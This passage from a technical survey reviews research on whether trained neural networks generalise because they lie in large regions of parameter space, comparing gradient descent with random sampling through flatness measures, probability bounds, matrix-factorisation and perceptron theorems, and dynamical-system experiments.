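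Other work on larger datasets does not settle the question. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* covers training sets up to the full 60,000 digits, but it measures the volume around individual trained networks, not the accuracy of randomly sampled networks that fit the training data. In Mingard and colleagues' comparison with 10,000 digits, posterior draws did slightly better than SGD, but those draws were not finite networks chosen only for labeling the training images correctly.

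## Do trained networks lie in unusually large regions of parameter space?

Normally trained networks lie in larger regions of parameter space than networks deliberately trained to fit the same data but generalise badly. On image tasks, however, some networks in much smaller regions generalise far better than the ones training finds. The size of a region also doesn't determine how likely training is to end there, because this depends on how many such regions there are and which starting points lead to them.

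The studies in this section start from one trained network and estimate how likely a random draw of parameters is to produce a network that behaves similarly. This takes much less computation than estimating a density of states over the whole fitting set, so it works for networks with millions of parameters.

### Measuring the region around one network

Huang and colleagues, in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, start at a trained network's parameters, pick a random direction, and move along it until the training loss passes a cutoff of 0.1. Call this distance r. A ball of radius r in n dimensions has a volume proportional to r^n, so the volume of the region is

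V = ω_n × (average of r^n over random directions)

where ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The formula covers only the points that a straight line from the network reaches without crossing the cutoff.

One study compared ordinary networks with "poisoned" ones, which were trained to classify the training images correctly and a second set of images incorrectly. On photographs of house numbers, both kinds of network classified every training image correctly, but the ordinary one got 97.1% of test images right and the poisoned one 28.2%. The regions of parameter space around the ordinary networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around the poisoned ones.

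In a network with 270,000 parameters, about the size of the one trained on CIFAR-10, a region only 9% wider than another in every direction would have a volume about 10,000 orders of magnitude larger.

### Regions of similar behaviour

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose mainly define the region by the network's outputs instead of its loss. A parameter setting belongs to the region if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the trained network's, averaged over a set of inputs, is below 0.01 nats. With two possible labels, changing a predicted probability from 90% to 85% gives a divergence of about 0.01 nats.

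If a region is defined only by training performance, it can contain networks with very different test errors. In the two-weight classifier, the settings that fit both training examples form a 60-degree wedge, and a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. All these settings therefore share one region, even though their test errors range from 0 to 22%.

Volume can again be infinite, for example when a weight attached to an always-blank pixel can take any value without changing the outputs. Scherlis and Belrose therefore define local volume as the probability that a newly initialised network, with weights drawn from a Gaussian, falls in the region.

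The average of r^n depends almost entirely on a few very long directions, which random sampling rarely finds. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume is 100^500 = 10^1,000 times that of the unit ball. But a random direction has components along all the axes, and the short ones limit r to about 1.41, so a typical sample gives an estimate of only about 10^150 for this ratio.

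To correct for this, Scherlis and Belrose multiply each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant 1, which turns it towards the flatter axes. For ordinary volume, the estimate becomes

V = ω_n × (average of (r / |Pu|)^n)

where r is now the distance to the boundary in the direction of Pu. In the ellipsoid, the best P multiplies the short axes by 0.1 and the long ones by 10, and every sample then gives exactly 10^1,000. For real networks, they build P from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already computes. On their smallest network this worked much better than no correction, whereas the full matrix of second derivatives, to their surprise, hardly helped.

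The estimate is very unlikely to be far too high, since the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. But it can be far too low, and nobody knows by how much.

### Results for image and language models

The largest network in the study is Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance of landing in its region at random as 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store one, so the estimate is probably a poor measure of how much information the model needs.

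One possible reason is that the estimated volume is too low. Another is that the Gaussian gives low probability to large weights. If training increased the typical weight from one standard deviation of the initial distribution to three, the density would fall by a factor of e^4 per weight. Over the whole network, this would lower the region's probability by about 54 million orders of magnitude, even if the region kept its width.

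Pythia's local volume fell quickly early in training and then declined smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose expected this because they interpret a smaller local volume as a sign of a more complex network. However, growing weights could produce the same trend.

They also repeated the poisoning test on CIFAR-10, with a network of 3.4 million parameters. As they had predicted, the poisoned network ended in a smaller region than the ordinary one, but its region was larger for much of training. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on the validation images and the poison images diverged strongly.

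Scherlis and Belrose call these results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but they distinguish several versions of it. In its strong form, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, which they think is probably false for real networks. A weaker form concerns whole regions and makes the chance of ending in a low-loss region proportional to its prior probability. They also propose a version that allows for some bias. For two regions A and B, both with low training loss,

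P(end in A) / P(end in B) = (prior of A / prior of B) × (mean density in A / mean density in B)

The density is the probability of a parameter setting after training relative to its probability at initialisation. Up to a constant factor, it equals p_bias with the posterior as the reference. The hypothesis is that the ratio of priors matters more than the ratio of densities. Local volumes help estimate the ratio of priors, but the experiments did not measure the densities.

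Pakman and colleagues note that their definition of the volume hypothesis concerns test error among parameter settings that fit the training data, not the size of regions with low training error.

### Better networks in smaller regions

Poisoned networks are an easy comparison because ordinary training does not favor wrong answers. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko instead compared ordinary networks with better ones. They trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 MNIST digits, then measured the region around each network in 500 random directions, using a loss cutoff of 0.1 on just the 60 digits.

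The networks trained on 60 digits had the largest regions but got only 67.5% of test images right. Those trained on all 60,000 got 97.7% right and had much smaller regions. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 19.7% with 0.1% of the data and 52.8% with all of it, and the less accurate networks again had larger regions. Some parameter settings therefore fit even a tiny training set and generalise well, but training on that set does not find them, plausibly because they occupy a small volume.

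More data changes which regions are largest. As Fan and colleagues added images, nearly every region shrank. The regions around networks that had not trained on the new images shrank rapidly, and often disappeared because the network's loss rose above the cutoff. The networks trained on the larger set then had the largest regions, though these were smaller than the largest regions had been with less data. Training can therefore find a good network in a small region, because the networks that had larger regions with less data no longer fit the enlarged set.

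On MNIST, the longest radius measured shrank roughly in proportion to D^(−0.184), where D is the number of training images. Going from 60 to 60,000 images therefore divides the radius by 3.6. For the network tested, which has about 235,000 parameters, this reduces the estimated volume by about 130,000 orders of magnitude. But the exponent depends on how the regions are measured. It was −0.26 with a loss cutoff of 0.01, and −0.09 when the random steps were not scaled to the size of the weights.

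When the training set stayed the same, networks in larger regions usually generalised better. Smaller batches and sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flat minima, both led to larger regions and higher test accuracy. So flatness can be useful for comparing training methods on the same data but misleading for comparing networks trained on different amounts of data.

Grokking complicates this, because when Fan and colleagues extended training on arithmetic modulo 97 from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the region shrank steadily while test accuracy rose sharply. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites contrary evidence from an experiment in which steering networks away from flat solutions considerably delayed generalisation. That experiment used a different measure, relative flatness, which does not change when the weights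 are rescaled.

### The same function can be flat or sharp

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change the sharpness of a minimum without changing the function the network computes. For example, a network with one ReLU unit might output w₂ × max(0, w₁x) and be trained on one example with input 1 and target 1. All positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fit this example perfectly and compute the same function. With the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the largest curvature at such a point is w₁² + w₂². This is 2 at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so the second minimum is about 50 times sharper.

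Dinh and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network is at a minimum with nonzero curvature, its parameters can be changed to make the minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function it computes. They also prove that the region of nearly constant loss around a minimum has infinite volume. Flatness therefore has no fixed meaning until one chooses a parameterization.

Restricting the region to straight lines does not solve the problem. Multiplying one layer's weights by c and dividing the next layer's by c multiplies volumes by c^(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the layers' weight counts. In the MNIST network of Fan and colleagues, the two layers have 200,704 and 32,768 weights. With c = 1.1, the volume grows by about 7,000 orders of magnitude, close to the difference Huang and colleagues reported between good and bad networks.

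Fan and colleagues address this with filter normalisation, which scales the random steps in proportion to the size of the weights in each layer or filter. A step that changes a layer by a tenth of its size still does so after rescaling. They also give a two-weight example in which the volume stays constant under rescaling without normalisation. This happens because each layer has one weight, so n₁ − n₂ is zero, and the result does not hold for layers of unequal size.

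The volume still depends on scale under the Gaussian of Scherlis and Belrose. This suits their question, since a random draw is more likely to land near some equivalent parameter settings than near others. But it makes local volume a property of a parameter setting, not of a function. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes another remedy from earlier work, which is to specify a measure of distance between parameters and transform it along with the parameters.

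The prior P(f) avoids the problem because it adds up all the parameter settings that compute f. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) compared P(f) with local flatness. They added varying amounts of mislabelled data to a correctly labelled training set, which produced fits with very different test errors. Log P(f), estimated using infinitely wide networks, correlated closely with test error. Flatness correlated loosely with test error under plain SGD, and the correlation could disappear under Adam.

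They also continued ordinary training of one network for 1,000 epochs after it had fitted 500 digits. Its minimum became flatter, while its function and prior stayed the same.

### Many small regions and many starting points

The total volume of a kind of solution is the number of its regions times their average volume. If the bad solutions form one region of volume 10^15 and the good ones form 10^20 separate regions of volume 1, a random solution is almost certainly good, even though each good solution lies in a far smaller region than a bad one.

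Fan and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in modular arithmetic and on a spiral-shaped dataset. With enough training data, the networks found by training no longer had the largest regions. But nobody counted the regions, and the differences in volume were about as large as the variation between random seeds. Many small regions could also explain why, in the density-of-states study of grokking, typical fits generalise well even though individual networks move into smaller regions.

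None of these studies measured the regions around random fits from Guess and Check, so we don't know whether trained networks lie in larger regions than a typical fit does. We know only that their regions are larger than those of certain alternatives.

Even the total volume doesn't determine where training ends. In the two-weight classifier with training vectors of equal length, gradient descent always converges to the middle of the arc, although directions within one degree of the middle make up only a thirtieth of the arc.

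Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, calculated how training changes a tiny ball of starting points for a digit network with 4,810 parameters. Training left the ball's width almost unchanged along about 3,000 directions, stretched it along about 500 and shrank it along about 750.

Where training shrinks the ball, the density of final networks rises. Halving the width along 750 directions, for example, would by itself raise it by a factor of 10^226. The 3,000 unchanged directions don't alter the density, which is consistent with the volume hypothesis, but they also have almost no effect on predictions for ordinary test images. Scherlis and Belrose suggest using this method to estimate how many starting points lead to a given behaviour, which would test the hypothesis directly.

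Local volume has also been a weak predictor in practice. Teney and colleagues had found that untrained networks with more layers or larger weights often compute more complex functions, but a follow-up by EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, found that such networks did not have smaller local volumes. On modular addition, ReLU networks and networks with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, had similar local volumes, but more of the GELU networks eventually generalised. After local volume also did poorly at detecting misaligned models and unusual data, EleutherAI reported that it had no plans to continue this research.

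## What has been proved about gradient descent against random sampling?

Nobody has proved whether gradient descent generalises better than random sampling in the kinds of networks used in practice. The existing proofs concern simpler models. Random sampling provably generalises when a much smaller network could have produced the labels. But in a model that learns matrices, random sampling's performance falls to chance as the network gets wider, while gradient descent provably succeeds.

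### How much data random sampling needs

Suppose some function labels every input correctly, and a randomly drawn network computes it with probability p. Guess and Check then needs at most 1/p guesses on average, however large the training set, because the correct function fits any training set. The search in effect picks from a list of about 1/p candidates, which Pakman and colleagues point out reduces the problem to the textbook one of learning from a finite list of hypotheses.

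A candidate with true risk above ε fits N independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). The chance that any of 1/p such candidates fits is therefore at most e^(−εN)/p. To keep this below δ, it is enough that

N ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If p is 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion, and we want at most 5% error with 99% confidence, then ln(1/p) is 27.7 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so N is (27.7 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 650 examples. Halving p doubles the number of guesses but adds only 14 examples.

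This argument treats the number of guesses as fixed, but that number is random and depends on the training set. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) handles this by bounding the length of the search, and its lemma requires about 870 examples in the same case. Bayes' rule gives the smaller number directly. The posterior probability of the bad functions is the prior probability of the bad functions that fit, divided by P(S). The numerator averages at most e^(−εN) over training sets, and P(S) is never below p.

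Buzaglo and colleagues also prove the volume hypothesis for this setting. In the example, for at least 99% of training sets of 1,190 examples, functions with an error of 5% or more make up less than 1% of the posterior.

The only remaining difficulty is the size of p, which cannot exceed P(S). For the convolutional network and 10,000 digit images discussed earlier, P(S) was roughly 10^(−620), so the formula cannot guarantee an error below about 14%.

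### Random formulas

*Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) gives a lower limit on p for Boolean formulas. A random formula is a tree whose inner nodes are AND or OR with equal probability and whose leaves are input variables or their negations. The trees can be far larger than the target requires and still compute a simple function, for instance when an OR joins a simple branch to one that is always false.

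Let L be the number of AND and OR gates in the smallest formula for the target, and n the number of inputs. An earlier theorem by Lefmann and Savický gives

p ≥ ¼ × (1/(8n))^L

so ln(1/p) grows roughly like L ln n, and the size of the random trees does not enter. Berchenko proves that, as n grows, a random tree that fits s examples exceeds any chosen accuracy below 100% with high probability, provided that L is at most b × s/ln n. The constant b must be smaller than −ln(accuracy), which is 0.105 for an accuracy of 90%.

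For images of 784 black-or-white pixels and a million training examples, Berchenko estimates that the target may need on the order of 350,000 gates. That estimate uses a base-10 logarithm and omits b. With the natural logarithm that the proof requires, and an accuracy of 90%, the bound allows about 12,000 gates. A formula of that size is still large, but it is unclear whether it could recognise anything interesting in a photograph.

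Berchenko concludes that good generalisation does not depend on the optimiser. Berchenko's theorem shows that random trees generalise without one, but the argument for infinitely wide neural networks is weaker. Berchenko describes gradient descent and Guess and Check as ending at the same Gaussian process, but according to the formulas of Lee and colleagues, this happens only in special cases, such as when only the last layer is trained.

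### A small network inside a large one

Buzaglo and colleagues find a lower limit on p for neural networks. They call the random network the student, and assume that a narrower network of the same depth, the teacher, gives every input its correct label. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and all values are equally likely. The activation function must output zero when its input is zero.

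Consider a student with d inputs, K hidden units, one output and no bias terms, and a teacher with only k hidden units. The student computes the same function as the teacher if k of its units copy the teacher's weights and the outgoing weights of all its other units are zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any values. This fixes dk + K weights, so

p ≥ Q^(−(dk + K))

With 100 inputs, 5 teacher units, 1,000 student units and four possible values per weight, the exponent is 1,500. The formula for N then gives about 42,000 examples at 5% error and 99% confidence. Counting every setting of the student's 101,000 weights would give 2.8 million examples, and learning with the teacher's own architecture would take about 14,000.

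In deeper networks, the bound contains products of the teacher's layer widths and the student's, which grow quickly. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce the cost by giving each unit a scale factor, as some common normalisation methods do. A single zero then switches off a whole unit, and the bound becomes

ln(1/p) ≤ Σ (d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l) ln Q

where d*_l and d_l are the widths of layer l in the teacher and the student. The student's width now only adds to the total. They prove a similar bound for convolutional networks, with channels in place of units.

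Of the theorems about random sampling, this one comes closest to practical networks, since it covers deep convolutional networks of finite width. The open question is whether a small teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues work backwards from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and ResNet50, a standard image network with a test error of about 25%. Their bound would give that error if a teacher with a twentieth of ResNet50's channels, or about 159,000 parameters, labelled the images correctly. They can't check whether there is such a teacher, because training a network that narrow may fail even if good weights exist. (The theorem is also for two classes, while ImageNet has 1,000.)

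If the best available teacher makes some mistakes, the data needed grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. A version for continuous weights covers two-layer networks and replaces Q with the teacher's margins. With Gaussian inputs, the measured margins were close to the limits of numerical precision, so this version was no better.

None of these bounds compares random fits with trained networks. Even if random fits are guaranteed to have at most 25% error, gradient descent could still do much better or worse.

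### A model in which width defeats random sampling

The upper bound of Buzaglo and colleagues requires more data as the student gets wider. Because the bound may be loose, it does not by itself show that random fits get worse with width. Alexander and colleagues prove that they do in matrix factorisation, a standard test model in the theory of neural networks.

The task is to recover an unknown matrix W* of low rank. A matrix has rank one if every row is a multiple of the same row. Each training example consists of a known matrix A_i and the number y_i that results from multiplying A_i and W* entry by entry and adding up the products. The learner is a product of d weight matrices,

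W = W_d W_(d−1) … W_1

with an optional activation function between them. The width k is the inner dimension of the product, and it is large enough for W to have any rank. Generalisation loss is the mean squared error on measurement matrices orthogonal to all the training ones. An exact fit to the training data leaves those answers completely open, so the learner can get them right only by favouring low rank.

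For example, suppose the training data include three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix: 1 and 2 in the top row, and 3 at the bottom left. If the matrix has rank one, the bottom row is three times the top row, and the missing entry is 6. Without a preference for low rank, the missing entry could be any number.

The first theorem of Alexander and colleagues applies to activation functions with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as tanh or none at all. The weights are independent and symmetric around zero, and their scale shrinks with width so that W keeps its size. For any fixed tolerances ε_train and ε_gen, as k goes to infinity,

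P(generalisation loss < ε_gen | training loss < ε_train) − P(generalisation loss < ε_gen) → 0

With Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, so a very wide network found by Guess and Check does no better on the test measurements than a random network that hasn't been fitted to any data.

The proof uses the central limit theorem. Each entry of W is a sum of many small random terms, so in the limit the entries become independent Gaussians. Orthogonal measurements of such a matrix also have independent results. Selecting the matrices that fit the training data therefore has no effect on the results of measurements orthogonal to the training measurements. In the 2 × 2 example, the missing entry is Gaussian with mean zero, whatever the other three are.

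Alexander and colleagues rely on a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues for gradient descent. The theorem covers products of two matrices without an activation function and requires the measurements to roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. Under these conditions, gradient descent starting from very small Gaussian weights reaches a low generalisation loss with high probability. As far as Alexander and colleagues know, the two theorems together are the first proof that Guess and Check can do worse than gradient descent.

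One weakness of the comparison is that the two theorems treat the variance of the starting weights differently. The gradient descent theorem requires it to shrink at least as fast as k^(−13.5), whereas the Guess and Check theorem keeps it fixed as k grows. This scale affects random fits here as well as gradient descent, because the outputs have to match numerical targets. The Guess and Check theorem also fixes the tolerance ε_train, so it does not rule out that, at any given width, a strict enough tolerance would make Guess and Check work, although Alexander and colleagues rule this out under stronger assumptions.

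The collapse to chance also depends on the test measurements being orthogonal to the training ones. A very wide random image classifier gives correlated outputs to similar images, so fitting the training images does provide information about its outputs on new ones. That would explain why Peleg and Hein's random fits stayed well above chance at every width.

### Why depth can help

By contrast, the second theorem of Alexander and colleagues shows that Guess and Check almost always succeeds in a deep enough product. It assumes no activation function, a W* of rank one and norm 1, and a prior that rescales each random product to norm 1. With Gaussian weights at a fixed width, the probability that a random fit has a generalisation loss above a constant times ε_train falls like 1/d as the depth d grows.

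This is because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply. If every layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as the next most stretched direction, ten layers would stretch it about 58 times as much.

The other ingredient is a condition on the measurements called the restricted isometry property. For every matrix M of rank at most two, with A(M) the list of its measurements,

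(1 − δ) ‖M‖² ≤ ‖A(M)‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖M‖²

The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank at most two. If W and the true matrix W* both have rank one and give nearly the same measurements, A(W − W*) is small, so W − W* is small too. Any nearly rank-one matrix that fits the training data is therefore close to W*.

Alexander and colleagues checked both theorems on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements, running eight trials for each setting. With depth fixed at two, Guess and Check got worse as width increased, until it did no better than ignoring the data. With width fixed at five, it improved as depth increased to ten, the largest depth they tried, and approached the results of gradient descent. The pattern also held for leaky ReLU, which the theorems do not cover, though gradient descent did worse with leaky ReLU than with tanh or no activation. Ordinary ReLU set so many entries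 to zero that Guess and Check took too long to find a fit.

Depth helps in this theorem because it favours low-rank solutions and the target has low rank. If the target had higher rank, depth might hurt. Depth did hurt random fits in Peleg and Hein's image networks, where nothing guarantees that the target has the properties depth favours.

*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) derives the exact posterior for networks with no activation functions and a single output, where there is no rank to reduce. Such a network computes θ·x for some vector θ, whatever its depth. The training data determine the part of θ in the span of the training inputs. This part, θ*, is the shortest vector that fits the data. Under the posterior, the remaining part, θ⊥, points in a uniformly random direction at every depth, and the data can inform only its length.

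When depth and data are both large but much smaller than the width, Hanin and Zlokapa find that learning depends on one number, the effective depth:

effective depth = hidden layers × training examples / width

A network of width 1,000 has an effective depth of 1 if it has four hidden layers and 250 examples, or eight hidden layers and 125 examples. As the effective depth grows, the squared length of θ⊥ approaches ‖θ*‖² (1 − a)/a, where a is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs. If a = 1/4, this limit is 3‖θ*‖².

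Hanin and Zlokapa describe this limit as optimal extrapolation, because it matches the best estimate of how large the unseen part of the true weights is. A single random draw still predicts worse than the posterior mean, θ*, which gradient descent on a plain linear model reaches when it starts from zero. Both the mean and the draw miss the unseen part of the true weights, but the draw also adds a random vector of about the same length, so it has about twice the squared error when test inputs are spread evenly over all directions. In this model, depth therefore helps random draws match the size of the unseen part, but not its direction.

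### The bias depends on the starting scale

Gradient descent needed very small starting weights to recover the low-rank matrix. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, work out the effect of the starting scale exactly in a simpler model, the diagonal linear network. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but each coefficient is a difference of two squares:

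β_i = u_i² − v_i²

All the u_i and v_i start at the same value α, so every β_i starts at zero. Because of the squares, the slope for each parameter is proportional to the parameter itself, so parameters grow or shrink exponentially. With a single training input x and very small steps, gradient descent ends at

β_i = 2α² sinh(c x_i)

where c takes the value that makes the output fit. If α is large, c is small, and sinh is almost a straight line near zero. The coefficients are then proportional to the inputs, which gives the fit with the smallest sum of squares. If α is small, c must be large, and the exponential growth of sinh gives nearly all the weight to the largest input.

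When the training input is (1, 2) and the target is 2, gradient descent starting from α = 1 ends at about (0.39, 0.80). From α = 0.1 it ends at (0.10, 0.95), and from α = 0.01 at (0.01, 0.995). All three solutions fit the training data exactly. If the true function is the second input, reducing α from 1 to 0.01 lowers the error on the new input (1, 0) from 0.39 to 0.01, with the same data and optimiser.

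With any number of examples, Woodworth and colleagues prove that if gradient descent with infinitesimal steps reaches a fit, it is the one that minimises

Q_α(β) = α² Σ q(β_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For large α, Q_α behaves like the sum of squares of the coefficients. For small α, it behaves like the sum of their absolute values, which favours solutions with many coefficients near zero. If only r of d inputs matter, training needs on the order of r log d examples when α is small and on the order of d when α is large. For 5 relevant inputs out of 1,000, these are about 35 and 1,000, up to constant factors. A moderately large α is enough to reach the large-α limit, but reaching the small-α limit may require an α that is exponentially small in d.

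Q_α is an implicit bias term that we can write down before seeing any test data. Because all parameters start at exactly α, the distribution of trained models is a single point, which Q_α predicts. Woodworth and colleagues saw similar effects of initialization scale in experiments with deep ReLU networks.

In classification, the effect of the starting scale depends on how long training runs. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that infinitely long training leads to the sparse solution from any starting scale. If training stops at any finite accuracy, however, a large enough starting scale still gives the other bias. Vardi illustrates this with training that stops at a loss of 10^(−10), which most people would consider finished.

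### How far the maximum-margin theorem extends

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers is an infinite-time result of this kind. The reason behind it is that, late in training, the logistic loss weights each example by about e^(−w·z). If two examples have w·z equal to 10 and 12, the first pulls on the weights about 7 times as hard. Once w has doubled in length, it pulls 55 times as hard. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary matter, and

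w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

where ŵ is the shortest vector with w·z ≥ 1 on every example. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, so the first term comes to dominate and the starting point stops mattering.

Vardi describes how much of this holds for deeper models. Fully connected networks of any depth without activation functions converge to the same maximum-margin classifier if the loss goes to zero. Diagonal networks maximise a different margin, which favours sparse classifiers.

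For ReLU networks, the theorem concerns the parameters instead of the classifier. Let N_θ(x) be the output of the network with parameters θ. Once the loss is small enough, the direction of θ converges to that of a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i N_θ(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example

Among the theorems about gradient descent, this one covers the most realistic networks, including deep and convolutional ones. It excludes networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, and those with bias terms beyond the first layer. A stationary point need not be the best solution, even in its neighbourhood. Vardi adds that the known links between margin and test error may be too loose to explain how well networks do with realistic amounts of data. The theorem does not compare the margins of trained networks with those of random fits.

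### Solutions that random sampling almost never finds

The binary perceptron is a linear classifier with n weights, all +1 or −1, that must give prescribed labels to m random inputs. Solutions exist with high probability when m/n, the constraint density, is below about 0.833. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) proves that, at every density, almost all solutions are isolated, meaning that no other solution lies within δn weight flips, where δ is a positive constant that depends on the density.

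Flipping one weight slightly shifts the weighted sum for every input. In a typical solution with n weights, about √n of the inputs are so close to the boundary that this shift may change their label. With 10,000 weights, that is on the order of 100 inputs. If a flip changed each of 100 labels independently with probability one half, the new weights would still be a solution about once in 10^30 cases.

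A random fit is therefore almost certainly isolated, and an isolated solution should be very hard to find step by step, because nothing nearby indicates that it is close. Yet efficient algorithms solve the problem at low densities. One by Jo and Lee, which sets the weights one at a time, succeeds up to a density of 0.327. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, credit the likely explanation to Baldassi and colleagues. In work from 2015 onward, that group used non-rigorous methods from physics to propose that a tiny minority of solutions form large connected clusters, and that algorithms succeed by finding these.

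Mathematicians have since proved much of this picture. Abbe, Li and Sly showed in *Binary perceptron* (2021) that at low density a rare connected cluster of solutions stretches almost all the way across the space of weights, and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it with high probability. Gong, Huang, Li and Sellke proved in 2026 that if slight changes to an algorithm's input change its output only a little, the algorithm finds an isolated solution at most about 84% of the time.

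Li and Schoenbach prove that this probability tends to zero as n grows, for algorithms that fix each weight permanently before seeing the data that concern the next one. Their proof starts from the fact that, when only a few weights remain, those already fixed can belong to at most one isolated solution. To reach that solution, the algorithm would have to set every remaining weight correctly without knowing the data still to come.

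The distribution of solutions these algorithms find hardly overlaps with the posterior, so the total variation distance between them approaches 1. This difference does not affect test error, because the labels are random and every solution is right half the time on new inputs. The proof does not cover gradient descent, which revisits every weight many times.

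## What happens when the test data lie outside what training covered?

In most of the experiments so far, the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. When they come from conditions that training never covered, a network can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still get the new conditions completely wrong, as usually happened in the experiments of Göring and colleagues. They attribute the failures largely to the implicit bias of training, but they never sampled random fits, so they can't rule out that most networks that fit the same data would fail too.

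### A system with two resting states

Their main test case is the Duffing oscillator, whose state consists of a position x and a velocity y:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −y/2 + x − x³/10

The equations describe a ball that rolls with friction along a track with two valleys. The ball comes to rest at the bottom of one valley, at x = −3.16 or x = 3.16, depending on its starting position and velocity. Each resting state is an attractor, which is a state or set of states (such as a repeating cycle or a chaotic set) that trajectories approach and then never leave. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin. *Basins of Attraction* (2025) calls a system multistable when its long-term behaviour depends in this way on its starting state.

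Göring and colleagues train a model on trajectories from one basin and test it on both. They use two measures other than ordinary prediction error, which is a poor test for models of chaotic systems. In such a system, two trajectories that start at almost the same point soon separate, so a small rounding error would make even a perfect model seem to fail.

The statistical error compares how much time the true system and the model spend in each part of the state space. It projects both distributions onto a random line, measures how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other, and averages over many lines and starting points. The topological error is the fraction of starting points from which the model settles into the wrong kind of behaviour or the wrong place. To count as correct, the model's attractor must lie close to the true one, and nearby trajectories must converge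 or separate there in the same directions and at a similar maximum rate.

If a model sends every starting point to the left valley when half of them belong to the right one, its topological error is 0.5. The valleys are mirror images, so trajectories converge equally fast in both, and the mistake is detectable only by checking where they end up. The valley bottoms are 6.32 apart, which averages to about 4.0 over random projections. The long-run statistical error is therefore about 4.0 for starting points in the missed basin and about 2.0 overall. In general, Göring and colleagues prove that the error from missing an attractor is proportional to the volume of its basin.

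### When one trajectory determines the whole system

Some methods can learn both valleys from a single trajectory in one valley. SINDy, a widely used example, models each rate of change as a weighted sum of functions from a fixed list, such as 1, x, y, x², xy and x³, and estimates the weights from data.

Suppose two sets of weights both reproduce the same trajectory. Subtracting one set from the other gives weights for which the weighted sum of the listed functions is zero at every point of the trajectory. If this is only possible when all the weights are zero, the two sets are identical. Göring and colleagues use this argument to prove that one trajectory determines the equations in every basin, provided that this condition holds and the list contains the right functions.

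The circular trajectory x² + y² = 1 fails this condition. Adding any multiple of x² + y² − 1 to either equation leaves the motion on the circle unchanged but alters it everywhere else. If the list includes all polynomials up to the third degree, multiplying that expression by x or y gives two more sums that vanish on the circle. Every trajectory of a frictionless spring has this problem.

When the condition holds, the fitting set is a single point and the learnability distribution lies entirely at zero error. Any method that finds the fit will generalise, so an implicit bias term is not needed. But this depends on having the right list of functions. If the list omits the cubic term, SINDy recovers the Duffing system only near the training data, if at all, and if the list is very long, the problem becomes underdetermined again.

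The choice of data matters even when the form of the equations is known. *Inferring Coupled Stuart-Landau Equations from Waveforms* (2026) fits equations of a fixed form to a fluid system with two synchronised states. Two trajectories, one leading to each state, were enough to recover the main structure of the basins of attraction. Data from later in the runs, when the system was close to its final state, were less informative.

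### Infinitely many wrong fits

Neural networks have no such list, and with enough units they can approximate almost any smooth law of motion. Göring and colleagues prove that when a model is this flexible, fitting one basin perfectly does not guarantee that it models the other correctly.

The proof starts from the true equations and changes them only inside a patch of the unseen basin, where the new equations pull the state towards some point in the patch and blend smoothly into the true ones at its edge. The altered system is identical to the true one in the seen basin, but a state that starts near the new point stays near it instead of moving to the unseen basin's true attractor. The point can be placed in infinitely many positions, so infinitely many wrong systems fit the training data.

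The theorem does not imply that most fits are wrong. Infinitely many parameter settings can also compute the correct system, for example through the rescaling described earlier. We need a volume or a prior to compare the infinite sets of correct and incorrect settings, and the theorem provides neither because it concerns smooth equations in general. The errors it guarantees may also be tiny, since the patch can be as small as we like.

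### Networks trained on one basin

The experiments used three types of model. A neural ODE is a network that outputs the rate of change of the state. A recurrent network computes the next state from the current one, here with a hidden layer of ReLU units. A reservoir computer feeds the data into a large random recurrent network whose weights never change, and trains only a linear readout of its units.

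Göring and colleagues trained each of the three model types 50 times on four Duffing trajectories from one basin. All three reproduced the training trajectories but failed to generalise properly to the other basin. More data from the training basin didn't help the recurrent networks. The same architectures learned both basins when the training data covered both, with statistical errors between 0.0014 and 0.0027, so parameter settings that generalise exist.

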